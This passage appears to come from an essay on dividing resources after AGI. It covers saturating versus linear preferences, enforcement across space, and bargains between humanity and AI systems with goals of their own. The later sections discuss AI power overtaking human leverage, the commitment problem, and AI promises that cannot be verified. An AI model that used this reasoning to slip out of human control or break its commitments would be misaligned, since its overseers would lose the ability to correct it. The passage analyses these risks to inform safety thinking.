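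Waiting until everyone's values settle would avoid such regrets but could make agreement harder. While people are still poor, they mainly want things they can get enough of, but once they are very rich they may want more of everything. People may also be more willing to accept a fair procedure before they know what they would conclude after long reflection, and therefore which procedure favours them.

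A partial solution is to agree early but keep a reserve. If the saturating side keeps 10% of the resources instead of 1%, the linear side's satisfaction falls from 99% to 90%, but the saturating side would still get 10% of what it wants if its values became linear. The linear side gives up fairly little to allow for this change, though a side whose values changed completely would still lose most of what it then wanted.

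### Who would enforce the division

If defending territory in space takes far fewer resources than attacking it, as Millidge argues, each side can guard its own borders without an outside enforcer. But a promise not to torture anyone or threaten others concerns what happens inside those borders, so somebody would have to inspect distant territory and be able to act on what they found. A limited world authority could do this for the first decades after AGI, but not in galaxies that its messages take millions of years to reach.

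The settlers' own machines would therefore have to keep the agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, but nobody has shown how to build a machine that would keep such a contract or how rivals could check that it would.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a single AI system that carries out a compromise between its several owners. If the owners can't agree on what it should do, they may each build their own, which could lead to an arms race if the owners are countries. A shared system would reduce that danger, but it would be an authority that none of them could leave.

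Even bargainers who want a deal can fail to reach one if each holds out for different terms. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explores how AI systems that base their decisions on each other's inner workings could limit the harm from such failures. This would make negotiation safer but wouldn't determine how to divide the resources.

### Bargains between humans and AI successors

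Resources might instead be divided between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. Since most human wishes saturate, people would need only a small share, and they wouldn't need equal power to get it. In a common extension of Nash's method, each side's gain counts in proportion to its bargaining power. If the AI side has 99 times as much power as humanity in the example of the saturating and linear sides, humans still receive about 0.1% of all resources and 90% of what they want. If the AI side has a million times as much power, humans get only about 1% of what they want.

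*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists several reasons a powerful AI might make such a deal. Humans control its development at first and could refuse to release it. Each side could perhaps destroy the other during the transition. An AI might also want a reputation for keeping promises, in case it later meets other powerful agents.

Most of this leverage disappears as the AI grows stronger, which creates the usual commitment problem. The survey adds that people could trust an AI's promise only if they could read its mind, and if they could read it that well, they could probably build an AI that shares their values in the first place. A reputation would help only if the AI expected to meet others who could find out how it had treated humans.

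If humans have nothing to offer AI systems or threaten them with, what humans receive depends entirely on those systems' goals. In the example, an AI that freely gave humanity 0.01% of all resources would satisfy half of humanity's wishes, and one that gave 1% would satisfy 99% of them. Even slight concern for humans could therefore help them more than a treaty would, but people would have to instil it while they still control how AI systems learn.
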